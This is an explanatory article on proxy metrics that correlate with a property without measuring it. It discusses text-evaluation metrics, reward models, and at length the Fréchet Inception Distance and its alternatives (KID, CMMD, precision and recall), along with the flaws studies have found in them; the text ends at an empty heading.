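# Proxy metrics that correlate with a property without measuring it

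## What a proxy metric is and how it can correlate with a property without measuring it

A proxy metric is a computable number that people use in place of a property that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and economists use GDP as a proxy for welfare. In artificial intelligence, the property may be the quality of a generated image or the faithfulness of a summary to the original article. People can judge these properties, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer may want to evaluate thousands of outputs every day. Developers therefore compute a score instead, now often with a neural network.

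The target property is what evaluators want to know about. People usually justify a metric by arguing that it correlates with this property, meaning that outputs with higher scores tend to be better. (A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) But it is easier for a metric to correlate with a property than to measure it. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, illustrates this with an imaginary metric that estimates how difficult each question is without using the answers. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this metric would correlate positively with human ratings. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

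The 2024 shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) included a metric of this sort, a "sentinel" metric that scores a translation from the source text alone. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports that the metric's agreement with human ratings is zero under one method of calculation and 0.26 under another.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth distinguishes three kinds of proxy for a value. The first covers only some of the features that matter, the second covers all of them but weighs them too simply, and the third uses some other feature that happens to correlate with the valued one. Question difficulty is purely the third kind. A neural network's score can mix all three in proportions that nobody chose.

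### From outputs to a claim

Going from a system's behaviour to a claim such as "model A makes better images than model B" takes several steps, and each step can lose information.

Evaluators first collect a sample of outputs, and anything the sample leaves out has no effect on the result. A trained network then processes each output. In some designs, the network returns a score directly. In others, it serves as a feature network, which means the evaluators ignore its final answer and use its internal activations, a list of numbers called an embedding, to describe the output. The network keeps distinctions that were useful in its own training and may blur others. Two outputs with the same embedding are treated the same, even if they look very different to a person. The network can also pick up nuisance features, which are attributes, such as length, that change the metric but aren't part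 of the target property.

Next, a summary statistic compresses the embeddings or scores into a single number. The same mean rating of 7 can come from answers all rated 7 or from equal numbers of 10s and 4s. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a widely used metric for image generators, keeps only the means and covariances of the embeddings.

Interpreting a metric's value as "image quality" or "reasoning" can be a mistake even when the value was calculated correctly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science that separates four things: the broad idea people have in mind, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers often go directly from the broad idea to an instrument. Their examples include tests of mathematical reasoning. The MATH benchmark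 is based on problem-solving ability and FrontierMath on a system's potential contribution to mathematical research, yet readers may interpret a score on either as a measure of "mathematical reasoning".

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) calculates the total loss of valid signal in evaluations of AI agents by multiplying the shares that each stage retains. If one stage loses 30% of the signal, the next 20% and the last 25%, about 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic bound, not a theorem, and it assumes that the losses are independent. The percentages are also hard to obtain. The factor for the judging stage could not be estimated for any of the five benchmark configurations that Caban examined. Even without exact percentages, it remains true that a good last stage cannot restore signal lost at an earlier one.

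### Reliability, validity and the evidence for each

A metric's reliability is how consistently it gives the same value when someone repeats the measurement, and its validity is how well it measures the property it is meant to measure. A program that counts words is perfectly reliable, but its count would be a poor measure of helpfulness. Agreement between several judges does not establish validity either, since they may all be reacting to the same irrelevant feature.

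There are different kinds of evidence for validity. Content evidence shows how much of the property the metric covers. A test of "tool use" that records only whether software calls succeed leaves out most of what the phrase suggests. Criterion evidence shows how the metric relates to an outside standard, which in text evaluation is usually human ratings. Convergent evidence shows that the metric agrees with other validated measures of the same or a closely related property. Discriminant evidence shows that the metric does not simply follow measures of something else. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, a detector of text that demeans social groups should not turn out to detect hostile text in general.

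*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, reports that most metrics for generated text are introduced with evidence of criterion validity, meaning correlation with human judgments, on one particular task, and that later studies have often found no correlation or inconsistent ones. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which describes a method for generating metrics automatically, also treats correlation with human labels as criterion validity, but it separately tests whether a score falls when the output gets worse and stays stable when only the wording changes.

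Those additions matter because human ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes metrics that correlated well with ratings of fluency and consistency on a standard set of summaries. The same metrics did not respond when researchers put every verb into its dictionary form, which makes a summary ungrammatical, or swapped people's names, which makes it inaccurate. If fluent summaries are usually also relevant and accurate, a metric that responds to only one of these qualities will correlate with ratings of the others.

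### A worked example

Suppose that a metric computes, for each answer, the score

S = 0.6Q + 0.8L

where Q is quality, the target property, and L is length, a nuisance feature. Both have a variance of 1, and r is the correlation between them in some population of answers. The covariance of S with Q is then 0.6 + 0.8r. The variance of S is 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.96r, or 1 + 0.96r. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the correlation between the metric and quality:

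corr(S, Q) = (0.6 + 0.8r) / √(1 + 0.96r)

| Correlation of quality and length (r) | Metric with quality | Metric with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The top row might describe ordinary answers, in which the longer ones are usually more thorough. A validation study on these answers would find a correlation of 0.82 between S and quality, which most people would consider a good result. The middle row might describe answers whose writers had to produce a set number of words regardless of how much they had to say, and the bottom row might describe answers in which the weak ones are padded. The formula for S is the same in all three rows. If r falls below −0.75, the correlation between S and quality turns negative, and better answers tend to get lower scores.

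So a correlation depends on both the metric and the population, and "this metric correlates at 0.82 with quality" is incomplete unless it names the population. The coefficient also doesn't show what the metric measures. In a population where quality and length correlate at 0.82, a word count would correlate with quality at 0.82 without measuring it.

Padding a single answer might raise L by 1 and, by adding clutter, lower Q by 0.5. The score then changes by 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it rises even though the answer is worse. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.82, which described how quality and score varied together among existing answers. It doesn't imply that an edit that raises the score will also raise quality. With these weights, adding one unit of length raises the score as long as quality falls by less than 1.33 units. Selecting or training for a high S rewards such trades.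 Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes this situation.

### The same pattern in real metrics

Summarisation has a close parallel to Q and L. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied FactCC and DAE, two trained metrics that score whether a summary is faithful to its article. Their nuisance feature was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copying makes invention less likely, so density correlates with faithfulness, but density cannot distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an unfaithful one that copies just as little.

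FactCC correlated at 0.36 with human scores and at 0.59 with density, while DAE correlated at 0.38 and 0.76. Faithfulness itself correlates with density, but not strongly enough to explain why these metrics do. Density correlated with human scores about as well as DAE did, so if faithfulness were the only link between DAE and density, we would expect them to correlate at roughly 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.14. Noise in the human scores would raise the expected figure, but hardly to 0.76.

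Across all pairs of 16 summarisation systems, DAE picked the more faithful system 80% of the time, and density alone did so 81% of the time. Durmus and colleagues then compared only the systems that paraphrase heavily and stay faithful, which were the best at the time and hardly differ in density. DAE's accuracy fell to 38%, worse than chance, and so did FactCC's. This group is a small subset of the 16 systems, so the exact figure deserves little weight. There is better evidence that the metrics rely on density from a new metric, which the researchers trained with a penalty for encoding density. It reached 85% over all pairs and 59% within the same small group.

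*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes a similar case in machine translation, a WMT result in which leading metrics correlated with human judgement at up to 0.9 across a large set of systems, but some of the correlations were negative for the four best systems. Part of such a drop can occur without a nuisance feature, because the best systems are closer in quality. For example, a metric might equal quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its correlation with quality is 0.89 among systems whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, but 0.37 among systems whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.2. With only four systems, chance alone can also produce a negative correlation.

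*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* claims that a good correlation with a criterion does not show that a metric measures it, but a poor correlation shows that it does not. Rejecting metrics for poor correlation is sensible when the sample is varied and the ratings are careful, but on a narrow sample it would discard sound metrics.

Whatever its cause, a correlation found on older systems tends to weaken on newer ones. *References Matter* (2025) found that metrics generally correlated better with human judgement on summaries that predate large language models than on summaries written by those models. Similarly, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a small subset of the questions fail for the most capable models, which are usually the ones a developer most wants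 to know about.

### Evaluation metrics and reward models

A reward model is a network that developers train on people's choices between outputs, so that it gives a higher score to the output people would prefer. They then train another model to produce outputs that score highly. An evaluation metric is used to judge how good a finished system is. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the two are nearly the same thing. Both take generated content and return a score, and both should agree with human judgement. They also share weaknesses, such as scoring long or confident answers too highly. The two research communities are still largely separate, and fewer than 10% of the papers each cites come from the other.

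To show the harm done by this separation, Gehrmann ran two small experiments. One used a benchmark for reward models in which the task is to pick which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. On the harder pairs, CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, chose correctly 86% of the time from English into Chinese, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, CometKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%. The benchmark's baselines did not include a translation metric, and the English-to-Chinese result shows that they should have. That result does not show that CometKiwi is better overall, since GPT-4o did better in the other direction.

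The other experiment concerned whether a summary's content is attributable to its article. A metric trained on ratings from the same collection correlated with human labels at 0.59. The best general language model, judging with the same instructions as the human raters, reached 0.50. The trained metric's training data gave it an advantage, and Gehrmann leaves open whether flaws in the labels held the judges back. The judges also date from 2025, so the present gap may differ. The two reasoning models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%, which shows that judges can be very consistent with each other and still correlate only moderately with human labels.

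The equation for S therefore applies to both kinds of scorer, but they are used differently. A leaderboard metric scores existing outputs, whereas a reward model helps determine what outputs a system will produce next, and so changes the population on which its own correlation depends. Reward models also have to cover far more criteria, including whether a model was right to refuse a request, and their standards often reflect one company's policies. For these reasons, Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but advises against using one scorer for both jobs.

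### Why people use proxies anyway

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and different raters can reach different verdicts. A fixed program always gives the same output the same score, so a team can run it after every change and compare the results. *The illusion of a perfect metric* criticizes how researchers validate metrics, but still credits metrics with letting developers build and tune language systems without human feedback.

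People often need to answer a practical question, such as which of two systems is better, without knowing exactly how good each one is. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) tested how often translation metrics pick the same winner as people do when comparing two systems, using 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems. This agreement rate is closer than a sentence-level correlation to what a company needs to know before it replaces one system with another.

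In the worked example, S can serve this purpose quite well. When two systems write answers of equal length, S always ranks the better one higher. When one leads by 2 units of quality, the other needs an advantage of more than 1.5 units of length to overtake it. A moderate bias is therefore more likely to change the ranking when the difference in quality is small. An evaluator who knows the likely size of the bias can use the metric when the scores are far apart and send close decisions to people.

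Many teams already work roughly like this. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes using automatic metrics to choose which models go on to costly human evaluation. Human raters will evaluate any weak model that gets through, but they won't see a good model that was screened out, so the teams also need to check some of the rejected models by hand.

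## How a Fréchet distance turns thousands of images into one number

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores an image generator by comparing a large set of its images with a large set of real ones, so a single image has no FID. A low FID means the two sets are similar in certain respects. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to evaluate generative adversarial networks, then the leading image generators, and researchers have since applied it to most other kinds of generator.

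### The calculation

The evaluator runs every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet dataset. Each image's embedding is the 2,048 activations of the network's last pooling layer.

Next, the evaluator computes a mean and a covariance for each set. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages. The covariance is a table with 2,048 rows and columns, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training dataset as the real set and generated 50,000 images for the other. Those 50,000 images give about 102 million numbers, of which the mean and covariance keep about 2.1 million distinct ones. The last step combines the two means and the two covariances:

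FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Here μr and Σr are the mean and covariance of the real set, and μg and Σg are those of the generated set. The term ‖μr − μg‖² is the squared distance between the means, which is large when the generated images have different features on average. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The trace term compares the spread of the two sets and is zero when the covariances are equal. It also depends on correlations, so it is above zero if two features vary by the same amounts in both sets but rise and fall together only in the real one.

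When the features of both sets follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, FID measures how far the real points would have to move in feature space to be distributed exactly like the generated ones. It equals the smallest possible average of the squared distances moved.

Heusel and colleagues arrived at this formula by simplifying a stricter comparison. Showing that two distributions are identical would require comparing the averages of every polynomial of the data, and so their means, variances, skewness and so on without end. For practical reasons, they compared only the mean and covariance. They then assumed the distributions were Gaussian because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so builds in the fewest further assumptions.

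Heusel and colleagues tested FID on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, which they damaged with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, scattered black and white pixels, and unrelated ImageNet pictures mixed in among the faces. FID rose with every increase in damage. The Inception Score, an older metric that uses the network's class predictions and no real images, fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Heusel and colleagues described FID as consistent with both the disturbances and human judgment, but the experiment included no human ratings. It doesn't show that people would agree with FID about two good generators, though they would surely agree that a heavily blurred face is worse than a clear one. The comparison with the Inception Score may also depend on details of the set-up, since *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) found that the score tracked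 similar damage better than it had in this experiment.

### The formula with a single feature

With only one feature, the covariances become ordinary variances, and the trace term becomes σr² + σg² − 2σrσg, or (σr − σg)². The whole formula is then

FID = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

Suppose the real values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated values follow one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. FID is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Moving each point x to 0.5 + 1.5x turns the real distribution into the generated one with the smallest possible average squared distance. Each point moves by 0.5 + 0.5x, and the square of this averages 0.5, which equals the FID.

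Now suppose half the generated values are −1 and the other half are +1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so FID is 0, the best possible result. But this set has no points near 0, where the normal distribution is densest, and no variety beyond its two values. If every negative real point were moved to −1 and every positive one to +1, the average squared distance moved would be about 0.40. FID doesn't capture this difference because it uses only the mean and standard deviation of each set.

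### Non-normal features and small samples

Inception features are not normally distributed. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) explains that the last pooling layer averages values after the network has set the negative ones to zero, so the features are never negative and cannot follow a normal distribution. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, add that a good classifier should produce roughly one cluster of features per class, whereas a normal distribution has a single peak. They applied three standard normality tests to the features of 30,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, and all three rejected normality with p-values of practically zero.

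Jayasumana and colleagues also built a two-dimensional version of the example with −1 and +1. They moved four clusters apart while shrinking each one to keep the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet formula returned 0 at every stage.

Sample size causes a separate error. Two samples from the same source never have exactly the same mean and covariance, and because FID cannot be negative, these chance differences always raise it above zero. For n values from a standard normal distribution, compared with the known mean and standard deviation, the distance averages about 1.5/n instead of zero. This error is tiny for one feature, but the part that comes from the covariance grows roughly with the square of the number of features, and FID uses 2,048.

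Bińkowski and colleagues measured this bias by comparing the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The two sets should have almost the same distribution, but the estimate from 10,000 images was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew. FIDs are therefore comparable only when computed from the same number of images, and even then the comparison can be wrong because the bias can differ between generators. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which FIDs from samples of 50,000 reliably put two models in the wrong order. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the mistake, because the estimates would be wrong by nearly the same amount each time. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images to get a reliable FID for one Stable Diffusion model.

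*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows the two faults together in one experiment. Starting from random noise, Chen optimised a batch of 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance resembled those of real ImageNet pictures. The result still looked like noise to a person, yet its FID was 24.7, while 512 real images not used in the optimisation scored 58.6. The real images scored badly mainly because 512 is far too few to estimate the covariance. With larger samples their FID would fall towards zero, so the reversed ranking depends on the small batch. But even with larger batches, unrecognisable images could nearly match the mean and covariance of real ones.

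### Fidelity and diversity in one number

A generator can fail by making unrealistic images or by making realistic images that are all alike. Evaluators call realism fidelity and variety diversity, and FID combines the two in one score. In the one-feature example, generated values with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5 have an FID of 0.5. Values with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 also have an FID of 0.5, because the formula squares the difference in spread, which removes its sign. The wider set contains extreme values that are rare in the real data, while the narrower set leaves out much of the real variety.

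Chen points out that this matters for guidance, a setting that makes diffusion models follow the prompt more closely. Low guidance can produce outputs that stray from the real distribution, while high guidance can make them too similar to each other. FID can rise in both cases, so its value doesn't show whether to raise or lower guidance.

Precision and recall, which Sajjadi and colleagues introduced for generative models in 2018, measure fidelity and diversity separately. In a common version, the evaluator draws a ball around each real embedding, just large enough to reach its nearest few neighbours. Precision is the share of generated embeddings that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real embeddings that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated ones. A generator that repeats one perfect image would have a precision near 1 and a recall near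 0, as would the set of values at −1 and +1, which FID could not distinguish from the real data.

A real image far from its neighbours gets a large ball, which can include poor generated images and inflate precision. The later metrics density and coverage are less sensitive to such outliers. *M3-Score* (2026) proposes evaluating generated radiology images by measuring fidelity and coverage separately and adding memorisation as another axis. The addition is sensible because a generator that copied the reference images would have an FID of 0. All these numbers still describe positions in feature space, so "fidelity" means closeness to real embeddings, regardless of how the images look.

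### Kernel distances

Other repairs keep a single number but replace the Fréchet formula. One uses the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two embeddings. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two generated embeddings, plus the average between two real ones, minus twice the average between a generated and a real one. If the generated and real embeddings have the same distribution, these averages cancel.

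Bińkowski and colleagues applied this idea to Inception features and called the result the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Their kernel is k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. KID assumes no particular distribution, and its standard estimator has no bias, so it settled near zero on the CIFAR-10 comparison even with small samples. With one feature, expanding the cube gives

KID = 3(difference in means)² + 3(difference in mean squares)² + (difference in mean cubes)²

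KID therefore accounts for skewness, which FID omits. It still returns 0 when the values at −1 and +1 are compared with a standard normal distribution, because both have a mean of 0, a mean square of 1 and a mean cube of 0. Chen notes that KID is zero whenever two distributions have the same first three moments.

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which uses a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). In principle, the MMD with this kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical. CMMD also replaces Inception with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with text descriptions. The table applies the three formulas to single-feature examples, each compared with a standard normal distribution. It uses σ = 1 for the Gaussian kernel, and its columns are on different scales.

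| Generated values | Fréchet formula | KID's cubic kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5, deviation 1.5 | 0.5 | 19.75 | 0.062 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, deviation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.133 |
| Normal, mean 0.71, deviation 1 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.092 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |

Only the Gaussian kernel detects the two clusters. The kernels also rank the other sets in opposite orders. The cubic kernel penalises the widest set most, because cubing magnifies extreme values, while the Gaussian kernel penalises the narrowest most. Neither ranking is the correct order of quality, so the choice of kernel partly determines which faults count most. The Gaussian kernel also requires a choice of width, σ. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, warn that with a poorly chosen width, MMD needs many more samples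 to detect a difference. Jayasumana and colleagues fix σ at 10 and report that other widths did not much change the trends.

### When worse images have a better FID

Heusel and colleagues had tested FID on damage such as noise and blur. Jayasumana and colleagues tried a subtler kind. They encoded images from Muse, a text-to-image model, as grids of discrete codes, replaced each code with a random one with 20% probability, and decoded the result. The images became visibly distorted, but FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02, which would normally count as an improvement. CMMD rose from 0.721 to 1.190. FID also fell over the first few levels of distortion when they damaged real COCO photographs in this way and compared them with the clean originals. This second test is stronger evidence against FID because the distorted images were made from the reference photographs, so a difference in subject matter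 cannot explain the result.

They also asked people to compare images from the full Muse model with images from a version that they had stopped early to reduce its quality. Three raters judged each pair, for 1,633 prompts.

| | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' choice | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

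KID has neither FID's Gaussian assumption nor its sample-size bias, yet it ranked the two models as FID did, contrary to the raters' preference. A version of FID that extrapolates to an infinite sample made the same error. The faults of the Fréchet formula therefore cannot fully explain this error, and the Inception features probably contributed to it. The study does not isolate the features' effect, because CMMD changes both the network and the kernel. It also covers only one pair of models, for which FID was already known to favour the early-stopped version. The study shows that FID can contradict a near-unanimous human preference, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

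### What changes when a sampler takes more steps

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) examined a similar contradiction in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from noise and removes it over a chosen number of steps. More steps reduce the numerical error in each image and raise ImageReward, the score of a reward model for images. But on COCO, more steps also raise FID. Lee and Kim call this a sign reversal.

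To find its source, they split FID into parts. The cheapest way of turning the real distribution into the generated one, under the Gaussian assumption, moves each real embedding x to a new position T(x). For any direction w in feature space, they define

FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

which is the part of the squared movement that lies along w. Over any set of 2,048 perpendicular directions, these parts add up exactly to FID. Lee and Kim chose the directions so that the first carries as much of the distance as possible, the next as much as possible of the remainder, and so on.

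Stable Diffusion's images, generated with 50 steps, had an FID of 14.6 against COCO. The leading direction accounted for 24.0% of it, or about 3.5 points, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret these directions, Lee and Kim listed 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness or a single clean subject rather than a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the COCO images closest to either extreme and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features. They then tried to reconstruct each leading direction from a few of these concept directions. Simplicity of composition dominated the reconstruction of the first direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the original (1 would be a perfect match). Along this direction, the generated images were on average 0.69 standard deviations simpler than COCO's. In the next two directions, the two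 sets of images had the same mean but different spreads. One direction related mostly to brightness, weather and setting, which varied less in the generated images than in COCO, and the other to food, which varied slightly more.

Lee and Kim then generated eight sets of images with 15 to 50 steps and measured how much each fixed direction contributed to the rise in FID. The leading direction accounted for 66% of the increase. The generated images were simpler than COCO's from the start, and extra steps widened the gap from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations.

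The leading direction accounts for two thirds of the net increase. The total rise over the first 440 or so directions was 1.62 times the net increase, and small decreases along the remaining directions cancelled the excess. The leading direction therefore accounts for about 41% of that larger rise. The direction's name is also approximate, because the direction is almost identical to the difference between the two sets' means, which can combine many attributes. When Lee and Kim measured the concept of simple composition by itself, it accounted for 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of the increase. The interpretation did hold with a different network, DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Simple composition again dominated the leading direction, though that direction accounted for only 14.0% of the distance and its reconstruction was weaker, at 0.41.

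The most informative comparison used six reference sets. With more sampling steps, FID rose against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, stayed nearly flat against MJHQ, a collection chosen for its aesthetic quality, and fell against two sets of portraits. The generated images also differed between comparisons, because each used captions from its own reference set, but the extra steps shifted their average features in a similar direction every time. That direction was away from COCO's crowded scenes and towards the portraits, so the same change to the sampler made FID worse against COCO and better against the portraits.

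FID measures the distance between a generator's output and a reference set. For someone who wants a generator to reproduce the variety of scenes in COCO, the shift towards simple compositions is a fault, and FID should rise. It is misleading when people treat it as a measure of average image quality. Lee and Kim note that developers often accept a faster sampler if its FID is no higher. Where fewer steps lower FID, a sampler could pass this test by producing worse images.

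ImageReward is also a proxy metric, so its scores cannot establish which images are better. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), which uses both metrics to evaluate a faster sampling method, cites experiments in which ImageReward matched human rankings better than FID did. But a reward model might favour clean, single-subject pictures regardless of quality. If so, extra steps could raise its score partly through the same change in composition that raises FID. Lee and Kim's main result for images is therefore a disagreement between two proxies. The Muse comparison is better evidence that FID can favour lower-quality images, because its raters judged the images directly.

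## What the feature network ignores

KID's failure in the Muse comparison suggested that the Inception features were part of the problem, not only the Fréchet formula. Inception's embeddings mostly preserve distinctions that helped it classify photographs, so they may lose others that matter to people judging an image.

### What recognition training keeps

A sharp photograph of a beagle and a slightly blurred one have the same label. Training gives the network no credit for telling them apart, and penalises it if the blur leads to a different answer. The network therefore tends to become invariant to blur, which means that its embedding changes little when the blur changes. Jia and colleagues describe this effect by dividing an image into content and appearance:

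I(content, appearance; embedding) = I(content; embedding) + I(appearance; embedding | content)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "when the content is known". Recognition training increases the content term and tends to reduce the appearance term.

The choice of layer also discards information. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) points out that the network's class scores are weighted sums of the 2,048 activations used for FID, so these activations correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes. Each activation is also the mean of 64 values, one for each position in an 8 × 8 grid over the image, which the last pooling layer averages. If a malformed hand changes a feature by 1 at a single position, the mean changes by 1/64, or about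 0.016. Rearranging the 64 values would not change the mean, so the embedding keeps no direct record of where things are.

But Inception does retain some information about texture and sharpness. ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. They keep textures that separate classes, such as fur and feathers, but classification depends less on telling convincing fur from slightly wrong fur. *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2023) altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs in four ways, each at three levels, and computed the FID between the altered and original sets.

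| Alteration | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 7.81 | 23.13 | 40.67 |
| Noise | 7.95 | 21.34 | 41.09 |
| Changed colour and brightness | 17.29 | 22.93 | 28.16 |
| 25%, 50% or 75% of images replaced from other datasets | 19.64 | 50.14 | 89.63 |

FID responds to blur. Replacing images has the largest effect, but a blur and a share of replaced images can't be compared on a common scale, so the table cannot show that FID responds too little to blur. Lee and colleagues make the narrower point that, at the medium level, noise, blur and colour changes raise FID by similar amounts although the noise is harder to see. They also tried untrained networks with random weights. These gave noise the smallest distance and colour changes the largest, which Lee and colleagues consider closer to human perception, though they did not test this with raters.

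They also took one generated face and found the five real faces with the closest embeddings. With Inception, all five were adults in caps, and caps are an ImageNet category. With random networks, the five resembled the generated face in colour and brightness but varied widely in age and gender. This is only one example, but it illustrates how much the closest matches depend on the network.

### Why a better formula cannot restore what is missing

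A network turns a generator's images into embeddings, and a formula turns the embeddings into a score. By the data-processing inequality, the embeddings can carry no more information about the generator's quality than the images do, and the score can carry no more than the embeddings. If two sets of images have identical embeddings, FID, KID and any other formula applied to those embeddings will give both sets the same value.

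The theorem allows a processing step to preserve all the information it receives, so it doesn't establish Jia and colleagues' conclusion that an embedding not optimised for quality must lose information about it. It also doesn't imply that an embedding with more information makes a better metric. Raw pixels contain all the information in an image, but the pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of quality, because shifting a detailed picture slightly sideways can change most of its pixels.

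An embedding can also contain indirect information about appearance. Suppose a network records only content, and two generators depict the same subjects, one sharply and the other with blur. Any statistic computed from the embeddings would be the same for both. If the blurry generator also produced too few animals, a statistic could favour the sharp one, and an evaluator might conclude that the statistic measures sharpness. Correcting the number of animals would remove the difference in score but not the blur.

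### Lowering FID without changing the generator

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied which parts of a generated image affect FID most. They computed the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and measured how strongly FID depended on the activations at each position of the 8 × 8 grid. On FFHQ, a dataset of human faces, the most influential areas were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception assigns portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and FID was most sensitive to the areas where those objects appeared. On a dataset of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the influential areas matched the subject much better.

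If FID depends on seat belts and bow ties, a set of generated faces could improve its FID by including them in the same proportions as the real images. To test this, the researchers used separate StyleGAN2 models, a type of generative adversarial network, trained on faces, cats, cars, places and dogs. They counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception assigned to each class, then drew generated images until the counts matched, discarding any that fell into a full class. FID fell by between 8.4% and 11.3%.

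They then generated 250,000 images for each dataset, gave every image a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. They drew 50,000 images with replacement, using these weights as probabilities. As a check, they computed the Fréchet distance on features from CLIP, which did not learn from ImageNet labels.

| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change in CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
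| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −4.9% |

The selection did not change the generators. Among the faces, both the lowest-weighted and the highest-weighted images included realistic and visibly flawed pictures in roughly equal proportions, so the selection had not simply removed the bad images. KID also improved, which was equally misleading.

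The researchers judged the images themselves and collected no ratings. The selected sets may also be slightly better in one respect, since a set with the right share of seat belts matches the real data more closely. That could account for some of the fall in the CLIP distance. CLIP is probably sensitive enough to register a large improvement, because in another of their comparisons its distance fell by about 40% alongside a visible gain in quality. Most of the 60% fall in FID, which would normally count as a breakthrough, therefore probably came from matching class-related features.

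The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a generative adversarial network whose discriminator, the part that scores the generator's images during training, uses a network already trained on ImageNet. Sauer and colleagues introduced the method in 2021. It greatly improved FID, but in their human study its faces tended to be less realistic and less varied than StyleGAN2's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of the two generators with roughly equal FID and similar recall. Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, and the CLIP distance also clearly favoured StyleGAN2. They believe the discriminator led the generator to reproduce the features that ImageNet classifiers detect, which FID also compares.

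They still recommend FID for monitoring a single training run and for comparing small changes to one model, partly on the advice of people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They warn about comparisons between different architectures or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce class-related features better. Published leaderboards mostly make this kind of comparison.

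### Generators that score better than real photographs

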